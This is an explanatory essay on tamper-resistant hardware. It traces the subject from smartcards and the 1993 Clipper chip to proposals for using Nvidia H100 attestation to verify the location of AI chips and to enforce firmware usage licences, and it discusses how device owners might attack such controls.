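# Tamper-resistant hardware as the foundation for mandated access and AI chip governance

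## What tamper-resistant hardware is and who attacks it

Tamper-resistant hardware makes it hard for someone who physically holds a device to read its secrets or make it behave in ways its maker did not intend. How hard varies from device to device. Bank cards, SIM cards, electricity meters, game consoles and mobile phones all contain some tamper-resistant hardware. Tamper resistance differs from tamper evidence, which makes interference visible on later inspection without preventing it, and from tamper response, which is a device's automatic reaction to interference, such as erasing its keys.

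The aim of tamper resistance is older than electronics. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* (1996) mentions weighted naval code books and one-time pads printed on cellulose nitrate, which burns fast. These measures depended on an alert operator and often failed in surprise attacks, so designers built the protection into the equipment. The VISA security module, which banks used to generate and check PINs, was in effect a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory, which erased the keys.

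A chip built to resist tampering by its owner can also enforce a government's policy. The US government tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in official access, and current proposals would do it with the processors that train and run AI models. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes location checks and usage licences among its options. The licences are signed permissions that expire, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops.

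### The owner as the adversary

Most security engineering assumes that the owner of a device wants it to stay secure. Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. They point out that a service engineer could disable the VISA module's tamper circuitry on one visit and extract keys on the next, but banks tolerate this risk because they keep the modules in a watched computer room and control service visits. With pay-television cards, SIM cards and prepayment meter tokens, opponents can get unsupervised access to many copies at once. According to USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, a report of the conference session, Kuhn opened his talk on the paper by noting that cryptography usually assumes attackers cannot get at the secret keys, while pay television gives them plenty of access to the hardware.

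A mandated control puts every device in that position. The law requires a function that the owner may not want, and the owner then takes the device away and can work on it with no guard or deadline. The number of copies an attacker has matters as much as the time available. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China. Someone with 2,400 identical chips can ruin twenty of them in experiments and lose less than one per cent of the stock.

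The holder of a tamper-resistant device may need very little to defeat it, as early pay-television cards show. The cards came with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster sent a signal over the air to switch off the unpaid ones. The card needed a higher voltage to record that change in its memory, and it drew this voltage from the decoder through a contact. Subscribers, who had physical control of both the card and the decoder, blocked the contact, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching. Later cards generated the voltage internally, which according to Anderson and Kuhn could raise the cost of an attack but did not make it impossible.

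### From a key in the silicon to the maker's certificate

Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres, has a chain of protections like those that most proposals for AI chips would build on. Nvidia documents much of this chain only in outline, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted traffic.

The chain starts at the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and by design only an internal security processor named SEC2 can access it. Nvidia describes a similar arrangement for its later Blackwell chips, with a private signing key that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine.

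At power-on, a chip first runs its boot ROM, code that is fixed in the silicon at the factory and that no update can change. The boot ROM is the root of trust, meaning that all the other checks rely on it and nothing else checks it. (Some H100 boards add an external security chip, which also checks the first firmware.) *T-Edge* (2024), a paper on secure edge computing, describes the general method. The maker signs the next piece of code with a private key it keeps, and attaches the matching public key. The device stores only a hash, or short fingerprint, of that public key. The boot ROM checks the attached key against the hash, then uses the key to check the signature.

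In secure boot, each stage of firmware, the low-level software on the chip's own controllers, checks the next stage's signature. On the H100, the first controller to start is the Foundation Security Processor. It checks the opening piece of firmware for a second controller, and that piece checks the rest. The firmware arrives with the driver and passes through unprotected system memory on its way to the GPU, so only the signatures keep out altered code. Measured boot runs alongside secure boot and records a hash of each stage.

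A party in another country cannot observe any of this, so the chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The H100 derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the key to sign a report of 64 measurement records. A verifier program acting for that party compares the records with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version.

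A signature means little unless the verifier knows whose key made it. The Device Identity Key therefore signs a certificate for the attestation key, and Nvidia signs one for the Device Identity Key, in a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so that a modified driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked. These checks authenticate the key directly, but the device that holds it only indirectly. Anyone who extracted a Device Identity Key could sign convincing reports on an ordinary computer until Nvidia revoked the key's certificate.

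Nvidia built the H100's chain for confidential computing, in which secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor, protect a customer's workload from the operator of the server. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the operator may control the operating system, tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, reflash firmware, and pull the card out. The model excludes opening the package to probe the chip's internal wiring, on the grounds that this is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. It also excludes any guarantee that the machine keeps running. These exclusions are acceptable to a cloud customer but not to a government that wants to control a chip in a rival's laboratory, and CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Yet RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*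 repeats without challenge a vendor's assertion that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

### Secrets, rules and proofs

Discussions of secure chips tend to conflate three goals: keeping information secret, enforcing rules, and proving a chip's state to someone elsewhere. CNAS gives everyday examples of all three. Some AI developers use protected hardware to train a model jointly without exposing their data to one another, the iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

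These goals fail in different ways. Once an attacker copies a secret key, the secret is lost permanently. Enforcing a rule may involve no secret. The signature check at start-up, for example, uses a public key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. The attacker has to make the check give the wrong result, perhaps by fault injection (causing a brief hardware error at the right moment), and may have to do so on every chip at every start. A proof fails if its private key leaks or if someone alters the measuring code.

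An attacker's target on an AI chip depends on whether the hardware enforces a rule or proves a fact. A usage licence is a rule, and even excellent protection for the identity key does not help if a voltage pulse can skip the licence check. If a chip instead has to prove its location by signing a reply to a server's signal, an attacker could use a stolen key in a permitted country to answer for a chip that has left.

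### Three ways into a chip

Hardware specialists classify physical attacks by how far the attacker opens the device. Non-invasive and invasive attacks were already standard categories in 2001, when Skorobogatov posted a definition at Cambridge, *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, that added a third category between them.

A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed. The attacker varies the voltage or clock signal to cause faults, or reads information that leaks through a side channel such as timing, power use or emissions. Skorobogatov's Cambridge lecture *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2010) describes a microcontroller that compared an eight-byte password one byte at a time. A correct byte produced a distinctive pattern of current, so an attacker could find each byte separately. This took at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts and under ten minutes, whereas guessing the whole password at once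 could take 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, attempts. Attacks like this normally leave no trace, and the equipment is cheap to reproduce, but they require detailed knowledge of the processor and its software.

In an invasive attack, the attacker removes the chip's package and makes direct contact with the circuitry, which takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. Anderson and Kuhn understood that some pay-television pirates used a focused ion beam workstation, a machine that cuts and lays tracks on a chip's surface. They typically disconnected most of a smartcard's processor so that a single probe could read the entire memory. These machines cost several million dollars, but pirates could rent time on them.

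Semi-invasive attacks also open the package, but they leave the chip's protective surface layer intact and don't touch its internal wires. They use lasers, ultraviolet light, X-rays and electromagnetic fields. This equipment is far cheaper than the equipment for invasive attacks. On several older microcontrollers, ultraviolet light could erase the "lock" setting that barred access to memory, because the designers had placed the cell storing it well away from the rest of the memory.

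Invasive attacks damage the chip, but an owner with many copies can sacrifice a few to learn how it works, then use that knowledge in a non-invasive attack on the others. Sensors also offer limited protection, because they can raise false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard processors with a circuit to detect an abnormally slow clock. Ordinary fluctuations at power-up set it off so often that the card's operating system stopped using it. The operator of a large data centre would likewise not tolerate processors that erased their keys at every dip in the power supply.

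### Who the attackers are

Abraham and three colleagues at IBM published the standard classification of attackers in 1991, along with the design of a family of IBM security products. Class I attackers are clever outsiders, who know little about the system's internals, have moderately sophisticated equipment, and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders, who have specialist training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills, use the most advanced analysis tools, and recruit class II attackers.

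The IBM group also graded devices by the effort needed to break them. Skorobogatov's lecture gives this version:

| Protection level | Typical devices | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Microcontrollers with external memory | Minutes to hours |
| Low | Microcontrollers with a proprietary access method | Hours to days |
| Moderately low | Microcontrollers with security features, cheap dongles | Days to weeks |
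| Moderate | Smartcards, high-security microcontrollers | Weeks to months |
| Moderately high | High-end smartcards, custom secure chips | Months to years |
| High | Military and bank equipment | Years |

Even the highest level is listed with an estimate of how long an attack would take. Skorobogatov adds that the levels are relative, because products designed for high security can have flaws and technical progress makes attacks cheaper, which moves a product down the scale.

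Anderson and Kuhn argue that buyers and makers of secure chips had taken such grades on faith. Their main example was a Dallas Semiconductor microcontroller from a series that a European signals agency had described as the most secure on general sale. It kept its programs encrypted in external memory, and one version had a metal coating to defeat probes. Kuhn, a class I attacker in IBM's scheme, broke it in a student laboratory in under three months, using a personal computer and about $300 of extra parts. The chip encrypted its instructions but had no way to check that they were genuine, so he fed it trial instructions and watched how it reacted until he could make it output its memory. He did not have to touch the coating or break the cipher.

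Defending against class III attackers was harder still, and Anderson and Kuhn illustrate this with nuclear weapons. American designers considered a code lock sufficient only deep inside a large, complex weapon. They added mechanisms to destroy the code and wreck the weapon, and armed forces guarded it. The only packages Anderson and Kuhn knew of that were designed to withstand a class III attacker with unsupervised access were sensors for verifying arms treaties, one of which sat in a steel tube under concrete and was subject to surprise inspection. In the paper's words, a designer can at most "impose cost and delay", and a senior agency official who read a draft agreed that no chip can keep its contents secret from an attacker with enough skill and determination.

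The Dallas break is a documented experiment, but the judgement about class III rests on open sources and unnamed officials. The chips of 1996 were also far simpler than an H100, and by 2010 Skorobogatov had noted that fine-needle probing had limited use on chips with features of 0.35 micrometres or less. The argument about access holds up better because it does not depend on any one technique. From this argument, Anderson and Kuhn also drew the design rule that losing a moderate number of devices should not be disastrous for the system. The H100's individual keys fit that rule, but all chips of that design share a boot ROM, and a flaw there could amount to a class break, which works on every device of the same kind.

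A state belongs in class III, though its money sets it apart from other attackers less than its other advantages do. Anderson and Kuhn counted several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories worldwide, some in universities. A pirate has to rent time in one, but a government can use its own and keep the results secret, so the hardware's maker doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A government can also recruit or plant insiders at the maker. The designers of nuclear controls assumed that attackers would have subverted military personnel and would sacrifice some weapons and technicians to get one working weapon.

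States also have advantages that come from sovereignty. Chips pass through packaging plants, board assemblers, shippers and data-centre contractors, and a state with any of these on its territory may get access to the hardware or its documentation before the buyer does. It can order companies and engineers under its jurisdiction to hand over equipment, keys or expertise and to keep this secret. It can also refuse entry to inspectors.

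An attacker's patience may matter most, because the boot ROM and the fused key are fixed at manufacture while methods of attack improve. But AI chips lose value as better ones appear, so a control that takes a state several years to defeat may have served its purpose by then. Whether cost and delay are enough depends on how long the delay lasts and how many other chips the same attack would unlock.

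## The Clipper chip: a classified algorithm sealed in silicon

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip that the US government announced on 16 April 1993 for voluntary use. It used a much stronger cipher than DES, the federal encryption standard of the time, and gave the police a way to decrypt whatever the buyer encrypted with it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, specified what the chip should do. The contractor Mykotronx designed the logic, and VLSI Technology manufactured the chip.

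AT&T prompted the plan in 1992 when it announced the TSD-3600, a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps. It therefore persuaded AT&T to replace DES with the new chip and agreed to buy a large number of the boxes. In a briefing for the White House, William Sessions (1993), then the FBI's director, put the cost of 9,000 boxes at about $9 million.

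### One encrypted call

The MYK-78, the version of the chip in AT&T's box, cost $26 once programmed, according to the government fact sheet *Clipper Chip Technology* of 30 April 1993. It ran Skipjack, an NSA cipher that encrypts 64 bits of data at a time in 32 rounds under an 80-bit key. DES used 16 rounds and a 56-bit key. Each chip also held a serial number, a secret unit key unique to that chip, and a family key shared by all the chips, according to *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), which drew on information from the government.

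Suppose two people with these boxes start a secure call. The boxes agree on a session key by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method of deriving a shared secret over an open line. Each box shows a four-character code, and the callers can read the codes to each other to check that nobody is sitting in the middle. Each box passes the session key to its chip. The chip returns a starting value for the cipher along with a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF. If E[x; k] means x encrypted under the key k, then

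LEAF = E[ N, E[K; U], C ; F ]

where N is the 32-bit serial number, K the 80-bit session key, U the unit key, C a 16-bit checksum and F the family key. The box sends the LEAF down the line, and the chip at the other end refuses to decrypt anything until it has received a LEAF that passes its check. The chips then encrypt and decrypt the digitised speech.

Police with authority to tap the line would record the LEAF and the encrypted speech. A decoder box holding the family key would remove the LEAF's outer encryption and display the chip's serial number. The police would send this number to two escrow agencies, each holding one half of the unit key. Neither half reveals anything alone, but combining them bit by bit gives the unit key, which decrypts the session key, which in turn decrypts the call. *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (Blaze, 1994), an account of a briefing by NSA and FBI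 officials at Bell Labs, reports that the officials expected the agencies to deliver the halves within about two hours.

Mykotronx was to program the chips in a vault on its premises, about 300 at a session. In the procedure Denning describes, an agent from each escrow agency types an 80-bit seed into a laptop. The laptop pads each chip's serial number in three ways, encrypts the results under the two seeds, and splits the output into the two halves of the chip's unit key. Each agent leaves with a disk containing one half of each key, and a third disk holds the complete keys for programming the chips. Officials might then destroy the laptop. These precautions were proportionate because anyone who had both seeds and the cipher could recompute the unit key of every chip in the batch.

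The secrets inside a finished chip differed in how much damage their loss would do:

| Secret | Held by | What someone who read it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Skipjack | Every chip | Build encryption devices with the same cipher and no escrow |
| Family key | Every chip | Read the serial number in any intercepted LEAF |
| Unit key | One chip | With the family key, decrypt intercepted calls that this chip encrypted |

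### Why the NSA kept the cipher secret

The government classified Skipjack, although DES had been a public algorithm. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gives the fullest explanation. Its five writers were outside experts whom the government had invited to examine the cipher. They wrote that publishing Skipjack would let people build devices that worked with genuine Clipper chips but did not produce a proper LEAF, and would expose design techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified information.

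The policy therefore depended on the chip staying closed as well as on its keys staying secret. Even if the escrow agencies never lost a key, a published description of Skipjack would have let anyone use the strong cipher without giving police access. Two people could have used it in their own software to make encrypted calls to each other. To call someone with a genuine chip, they would also have needed a LEAF that the chip accepted, which required the family key and the checksum method, both also kept inside the chip.

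By Blaze's account, the FBI's representative among the officials who visited Bell Labs expected the scheme to catch only stupid criminals. The government worried that it would be supplying a strong cipher that criminals could easily use against it. The officials also doubted that even encryption devices built to government specifications could be kept physically secure. They expected these devices to reach the black market, especially abroad, and escrow was partly a response to that. They said that anyone who wanted US government cryptography would have to take it in hardware.

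### The 1993 review

Buyers could not judge the cipher because it was secret, so the government had five reviewers evaluate it instead of publishing it. The reviewers came from Sandia National Laboratories, Georgetown University, BBN, AT&T and Amperif. They met NSA staff for three days in June 1993 and three more in July.

The reviewers calculated that if the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much after 36 years as trying every DES key did in 1993. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are 2²⁴ times as many keys to try, and the cost would have to halve 24 times (24 × 1.5 = 36 years). They also concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack, which would exploit the cipher's structure to find a key faster than by trying them all.

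That second conclusion rested largely on the NSA's own work. The reviewers said that an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own at the NSA, with help from its staff, to check whether the output looked random, whether some keys were weak, and whether Skipjack shared a symmetry that halves the work of searching DES keys. They found no problems. Blaze asked the visiting officials what a short civilian review was worth when the NSA took eight to twelve years to design and certify a cipher. They replied that the reviewers had at least seen some of the internal results. The review is decent evidence that the NSA had been thorough, but it is much weaker as an independent test of Skipjack.

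The interim report is even weaker on the chip. The NSA briefed the reviewers on the chip's protection against reverse engineering, and one of them, Walter Tuchman of Amperif, looked into it, but the report gives no result. The reviewers left the rest of the system to a final report.

### What was claimed for the package

The fact sheet described the MYK-78 as "resistant to reverse engineering against a very sophisticated, well funded adversary", but it cited no test and did not specify the adversary's budget. No government test results supporting this claim appear to be public.

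VLSI's masks, the stencils used to print a chip's circuits, were unclassified, so an ordinary factory could make the chips without learning the cipher. Part of Skipjack was added later, in the vault. Anderson and Kuhn explain that the programming equipment fused links on the finished chip, and that the pattern of fused links created the classified algorithm and the device key. The links were made of amorphous silicon, which is harder to examine under a microscope, and the designers scattered oscillators over the surface to confuse electromagnetic sensors. *MYK-78* (1993), a mailing-list post by someone who had questioned Mykotronx's engineers, adds that the serial number and family key were loaded through two pins, which the equipment then burned out.

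Twelve days after the chip was announced, Tim May, who had run a chip-testing laboratory for Intel in the early 1980s, wrote on an internet newsgroup that analysing it would "not be trivial, but neither will it be impossible" (May, 1993, *Re: Clipper Chip Questions*). Some moulding compounds contain particles of carborundum or sapphire, so grinding through the package also ruins the chip. An analyst who got through could photograph the circuits layer by layer, but the photographs would not show data stored in the chip's memory. Reading that data with an electron beam meant keeping the chip running after opening it, which would take a lot of trial and error with few samples and no help from the maker. May thought the easiest route was to offer somebody money for the details.

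May guessed at how VLSI stored the secrets and got the type of memory wrong. Anderson and Kuhn had micrographs from a manufacturer's data book that showed how the links were built. They judged that an analyst could, with enough effort, recover the pattern by cutting the chip into sections and examining each one.

By early 1994 the NSA was making weaker claims than those in the fact sheet. Its officials told the Bell Labs group that the chip's tamper resistance was not absolute and that defeating it would take the resources of a national laboratory. They believed nobody could extract a chip's unit key without destroying the chip, but they did not claim that the chips would keep Skipjack secret from someone willing to destroy several.

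This left the policy exposed where a break would do the most damage. Each unit key belonged to one chip, so an attacker who destroyed the chip to get the key would gain little beyond access to calls already recorded. Skipjack and the family key were the same in every chip, so sacrificing a few chips would expose all the rest. Officials replied that anyone with a national laboratory's budget could design an equally strong cipher. That is a fair reply about an attacker who only wants privacy, but not about one who extracts Skipjack and publishes it, because everyone else then gets the cipher free.

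### Blaze's attack and the end of the programme

A user could defeat the escrow without opening the chip. In 1994 Blaze experimented with an NSA-supplied card that carried a related chip and found that the receiving chip could verify a LEAF only by its 16-bit checksum. A user could therefore submit random LEAFs to a chip until it accepted one, which took about 2¹⁶ (65,536) attempts. The chip at the other end would accept the same LEAF and decrypt normally, but the police would recover nothing useful from that LEAF.

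Officials replied that June in the *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards. They quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute search was too slow for setting up a telephone call, and said government researchers had known that a determined user could nullify the access feature and had accepted this. They added that anyone who wanted to avoid the feature would more likely use a different device or first encrypt the message with a second device.

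Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without him. Software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost, while Clipper required special hardware and a large database of keys that would attract thieves. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip. In a photograph caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device*, Blaze writes that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

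Skipjack remained in use after Clipper in Fortezza, a card that the Defense Department used to secure its computers and e-mail. Keeping the cipher secret now hindered the department's own plans. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) announced on 23 June that the NSA would release Skipjack and a companion key-exchange algorithm, and they were published the next day. The official reason was that industry could now make reasonably priced software and smartcards that worked with Fortezza. Schneier (1998) wrote in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and had no other way to get it. Key escrow had also been abandoned, so keeping Skipjack secret did little to protect law enforcement access.

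Schneier called the release a watershed for public cryptanalysis because outsiders could finally study a cipher designed by the NSA. The cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon published an attack on a version with 31 of the 32 rounds. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not extend to the full cipher. The reviewers' conclusion about shortcuts held, but with less margin than their confident wording suggests.

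### Whether anyone read Skipjack out of a chip

There is no public evidence that anyone has extracted Skipjack from silicon. The closest claim comes from Anderson and Kuhn, who say they were "reliably informed" that at least one US chipmaker reverse engineered the Clipper chip shortly after its launch. They do not name the company or the informant, or say whether the company recovered the cipher. No description of Skipjack taken from a chip is known to have circulated before the NSA published the algorithm.

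In April 2009, the hardware security researcher Travis Goodspeed opened an MYK-78 and posted a high-resolution photograph of it. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* page reproduces the image as a demonstration of how easy it is to open a package and reverse-engineer a chip. The photograph supports the claim about opening the package, but it shows only the chip's surface and connection pads. Reading the state of the fused links would take much more work. The cipher had by then been public for eleven years.

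The five years of secrecy, from 1993 to 1998, do not show that tamper resistance worked. Few chips were in circulation, and the NSA would not let product makers buy them loose. A criminal who wanted privacy could use free software instead, and a foreign intelligence service that opened a chip would have had no reason to announce it. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether the chip was very hard to read, nobody tried seriously, or somebody succeeded and kept quiet.

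### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who taught in France, set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that equipment gets captured and people talk, and that changing a key is much easier than replacing a whole system.

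Clipper met this standard for the two people on the telephone. Brickell and colleagues analyzed the cipher assuming that an attacker knew the algorithm, and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. The algorithm's publication in 1998 supported their conclusion.

Clipper's mechanism for government access violated Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mechanism had to withstand the device's owner, and it relied partly on keeping the design secret from that owner. The family key was about as exposed as the design, because every chip sold contained it and nobody could change it in a chip once the equipment had burned out the programming pins.

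Better cryptography could have fixed part of this problem. Anderson and Kuhn point out that public-key techniques can cut the number of universal secrets to a few certification keys, which an organisation can protect with several layers of security. If each chip had signed its LEAF with its own key, other chips could have checked the signature without holding any secret, and opening one chip would have exposed only that chip's signing key. The H100 follows this pattern, with an individual certificate for each chip.

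However, no arrangement of keys could have stopped people from using Skipjack in their own software once it was published. The government was trying to restrict access to a piece of information, and one successful extraction would have permanently ended that restriction. AI chips are different because someone who learns a chip's complete design still has to manufacture it.

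## Verifying location and licences with security hardware already in AI chips

The Clipper chip was new hardware made for one policy. Several proposals for AI chips would instead reuse the security hardware that Nvidia already builds into its data-centre GPUs, adding only software or a firmware update. The proposals cover two functions, location checks and usage licences.

### What the existing parts can do

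Location and licence checks would both build on the H100's device key, security processor, signed firmware and attestation report. The requester of an attestation report supplies a random number, which the chip signs together with its measurements. Location checks depend on this number because it shows that the report was not prepared before the request arrived.

Licences need two further features. Rollback protection makes a chip refuse firmware older than a set version, even if the old firmware is genuinely signed. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off and accepts changes only from authorised firmware.

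| Part | Use in a location check | Use in a usage licence |
|---|---|---|
| Device key and security processor | Sign the reply, so the verifier knows which chip answered | Tie each licence to one chip |
| Signed firmware | Runs the code that answers | Runs the licence check and the usage meter |
| Attestation report | Shows which firmware the chip runs | Lets the issuer refuse a chip with the wrong firmware |
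| Rollback protection | Blocks a return to firmware with a known flaw | Blocks a return to firmware with no licence check |
| Secure non-volatile memory | Not needed | Records which licences the chip has used |

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning looks like the obvious way to locate a chip, but GPS signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The usual proposal is to time a message instead. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known positions, and works like this:

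1. A landmark picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, which identify the chip.
5. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If t is the round-trip time, p the shortest time in which the chip could sign, and v the speed of the signal, then the distance d satisfies

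d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip. Ignoring p, a reply after 6 ms means the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. The round trip over fibre to a chip 2,600 km away, about the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen, takes at least 26 ms.

Radio waves travel faster through air than light does through fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave towers could in principle cover the 2,600 km and back in a little over 17 ms. A cautious verifier would assume this higher speed. The 6 ms reply would then put the chip within 900 km, which still rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin.

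The time the chip takes to sign also enlarges the circle. If signing takes 5 ms and the verifier makes no allowance for it, the radius grows by 500 km. The verifier can subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, because subtracting more would make a distant chip look closer than it is.

Real connections add more delay because cables take detours and routers hold messages in queues. A chip just across the strait from a Singapore landmark might take 20 ms to answer, which proves only that it is within 2,000 km of the landmark. Congestion can only add time, so the verifier can send many messages and use the fastest reply. It can also use several landmarks, since the chip has to lie inside all of their circles.

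How well this works depends on geography. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses Japan and China as its case study. Fukuoka, in western Japan, is about 880 km from Shanghai, so a landmark there has to get a reply in under 8.8 ms to rule out Shanghai if signals travel at fibre speed, or under 5.9 ms if they travel at the speed of radio. A data centre in Japan with a good connection could manage that. Hanoi is a harder case because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Even at fibre speed, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 ms, including signing time unless the verifier can safely subtract it.

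IAPS concludes that a software-only version is feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is little compared with the value of the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

### What the owner can do to the measurement

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away than it is by holding the reply for a few milliseconds or sending it over a longer route. This delay can make a chip that is in its permitted location look suspect, or keep the result inconclusive, but it cannot make a smuggled chip look closer to the landmark than it is.

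The owner could shorten the round trip only if a valid reply started its journey before the landmark's random number reached the chip, but the chip cannot sign a number it has not received. A relay computer beside the landmark doesn't help, because it has no key and must forward the number to the chip and wait. If the landmarks used predictable numbers, the owner could have the chip sign a long list of them in advance and keep the signed replies on the relay.

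The argument assumes that only the chip can use its key. If the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case had first extracted the keys of all 2,400 chips, as researchers have done with attestation keys from some server processors, one computer left in Malaysia could have answered for every chip on time. The landmarks also need protection, because if someone secretly moved one next to the smuggled chips, it would measure short delays.

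If the rules allow chips to stop responding to checks, a dishonest owner can evade them without tampering with anything. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using them as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Confirming a chip's location also does not show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the chips they rent would pass every check.

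According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. This shows that existing chips can produce the signed replies, but it is not evidence of how the scheme would fare against an owner trying to cheat.

Buyers can also deceive inspectors. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, describes buyers who fill the racks with non-functional replica servers, pass the audit and send the real chips elsewhere. A replica would fail a landmark check because it has no device key. In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found landmark checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining them with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because an inspector can catch a computer answering with stolen keys, which a landmark cannot detect.

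### A licence enforced by firmware

A location check alerts officials that a chip may have gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. A usage licence is meant to do that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of work, such as a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence.

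In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they have three features he calls relatively common: firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Each feature blocks a particular way of cheating on the licence.

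The operator first reads the chip's identity and the number of its next licence from the chip, and sends both to the issuer. The issuer has to decide whether this customer should have a working chip, but the request doesn't contain the information needed to decide. A shell company can apply for licences as easily as it can order chips. The issuer could require a new location check before each renewal, but then the licence would have the same weaknesses as the location check.

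If the issuer agrees, it signs a short message that names the chip, the licence number and the amount of use allowed. The chip checks this message with the issuer's public key, so opening a chip does not help anyone forge a licence. The issuer keeps the private key and can lock it in a vault, but anyone who stole it could license any chip.

The operator then loads the licence, for example from a memory stick. The chip never has to connect to the internet, which is why Petrie and others call the scheme offline licensing. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the number. This check assumes that the chip is running the genuine firmware and that the owner cannot make it give the wrong answer, for example by fault injection.

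The chip next records the licence number in its secure memory and rejects any licence with the same or a lower number. Without that record, the operator could load the same licence every month. The chip must also prevent the owner from copying the memory and restoring the copy later, since that would let the owner reuse one licence indefinitely.

A licence that expires needs a meter. Counting operations is safer than counting days, because a GPU normally gets the date from a host computer that its owner controls. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so a licence for 30 days of continuous use would allow about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, and a chip that sat idle half the time would take 60 days to use them up. The meter must also keep its count through a power cut. If the firmware saved its total once an hour, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and restart,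 leaving those 59 minutes uncounted. Firmware can prevent this by deducting each hour's allowance before the hour's work begins.

Rollback protection sets a minimum firmware version. Without one, an owner could avoid the licence check by reinstalling an older version, which would still carry a genuine Nvidia signature. But the licensing update can raise the minimum only after it has run on the chip. The H100 loads much of its firmware along with its driver, and an owner who already has both can keep them and never install the update. A firmware licence is therefore much better suited to chips that leave the factory with it than to those already in a rival's data centre.

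The issuer also has to choose how much use each licence covers. A smuggled chip keeps working until its current licence runs out, so a licence for a year's work could let a smuggler use the chip for that much work. Short licences limit this loss, but they make lawful data centres depend on the issuer for frequent renewals, and a week-long failure at the licensing office could stop thousands of chips in permitted locations.

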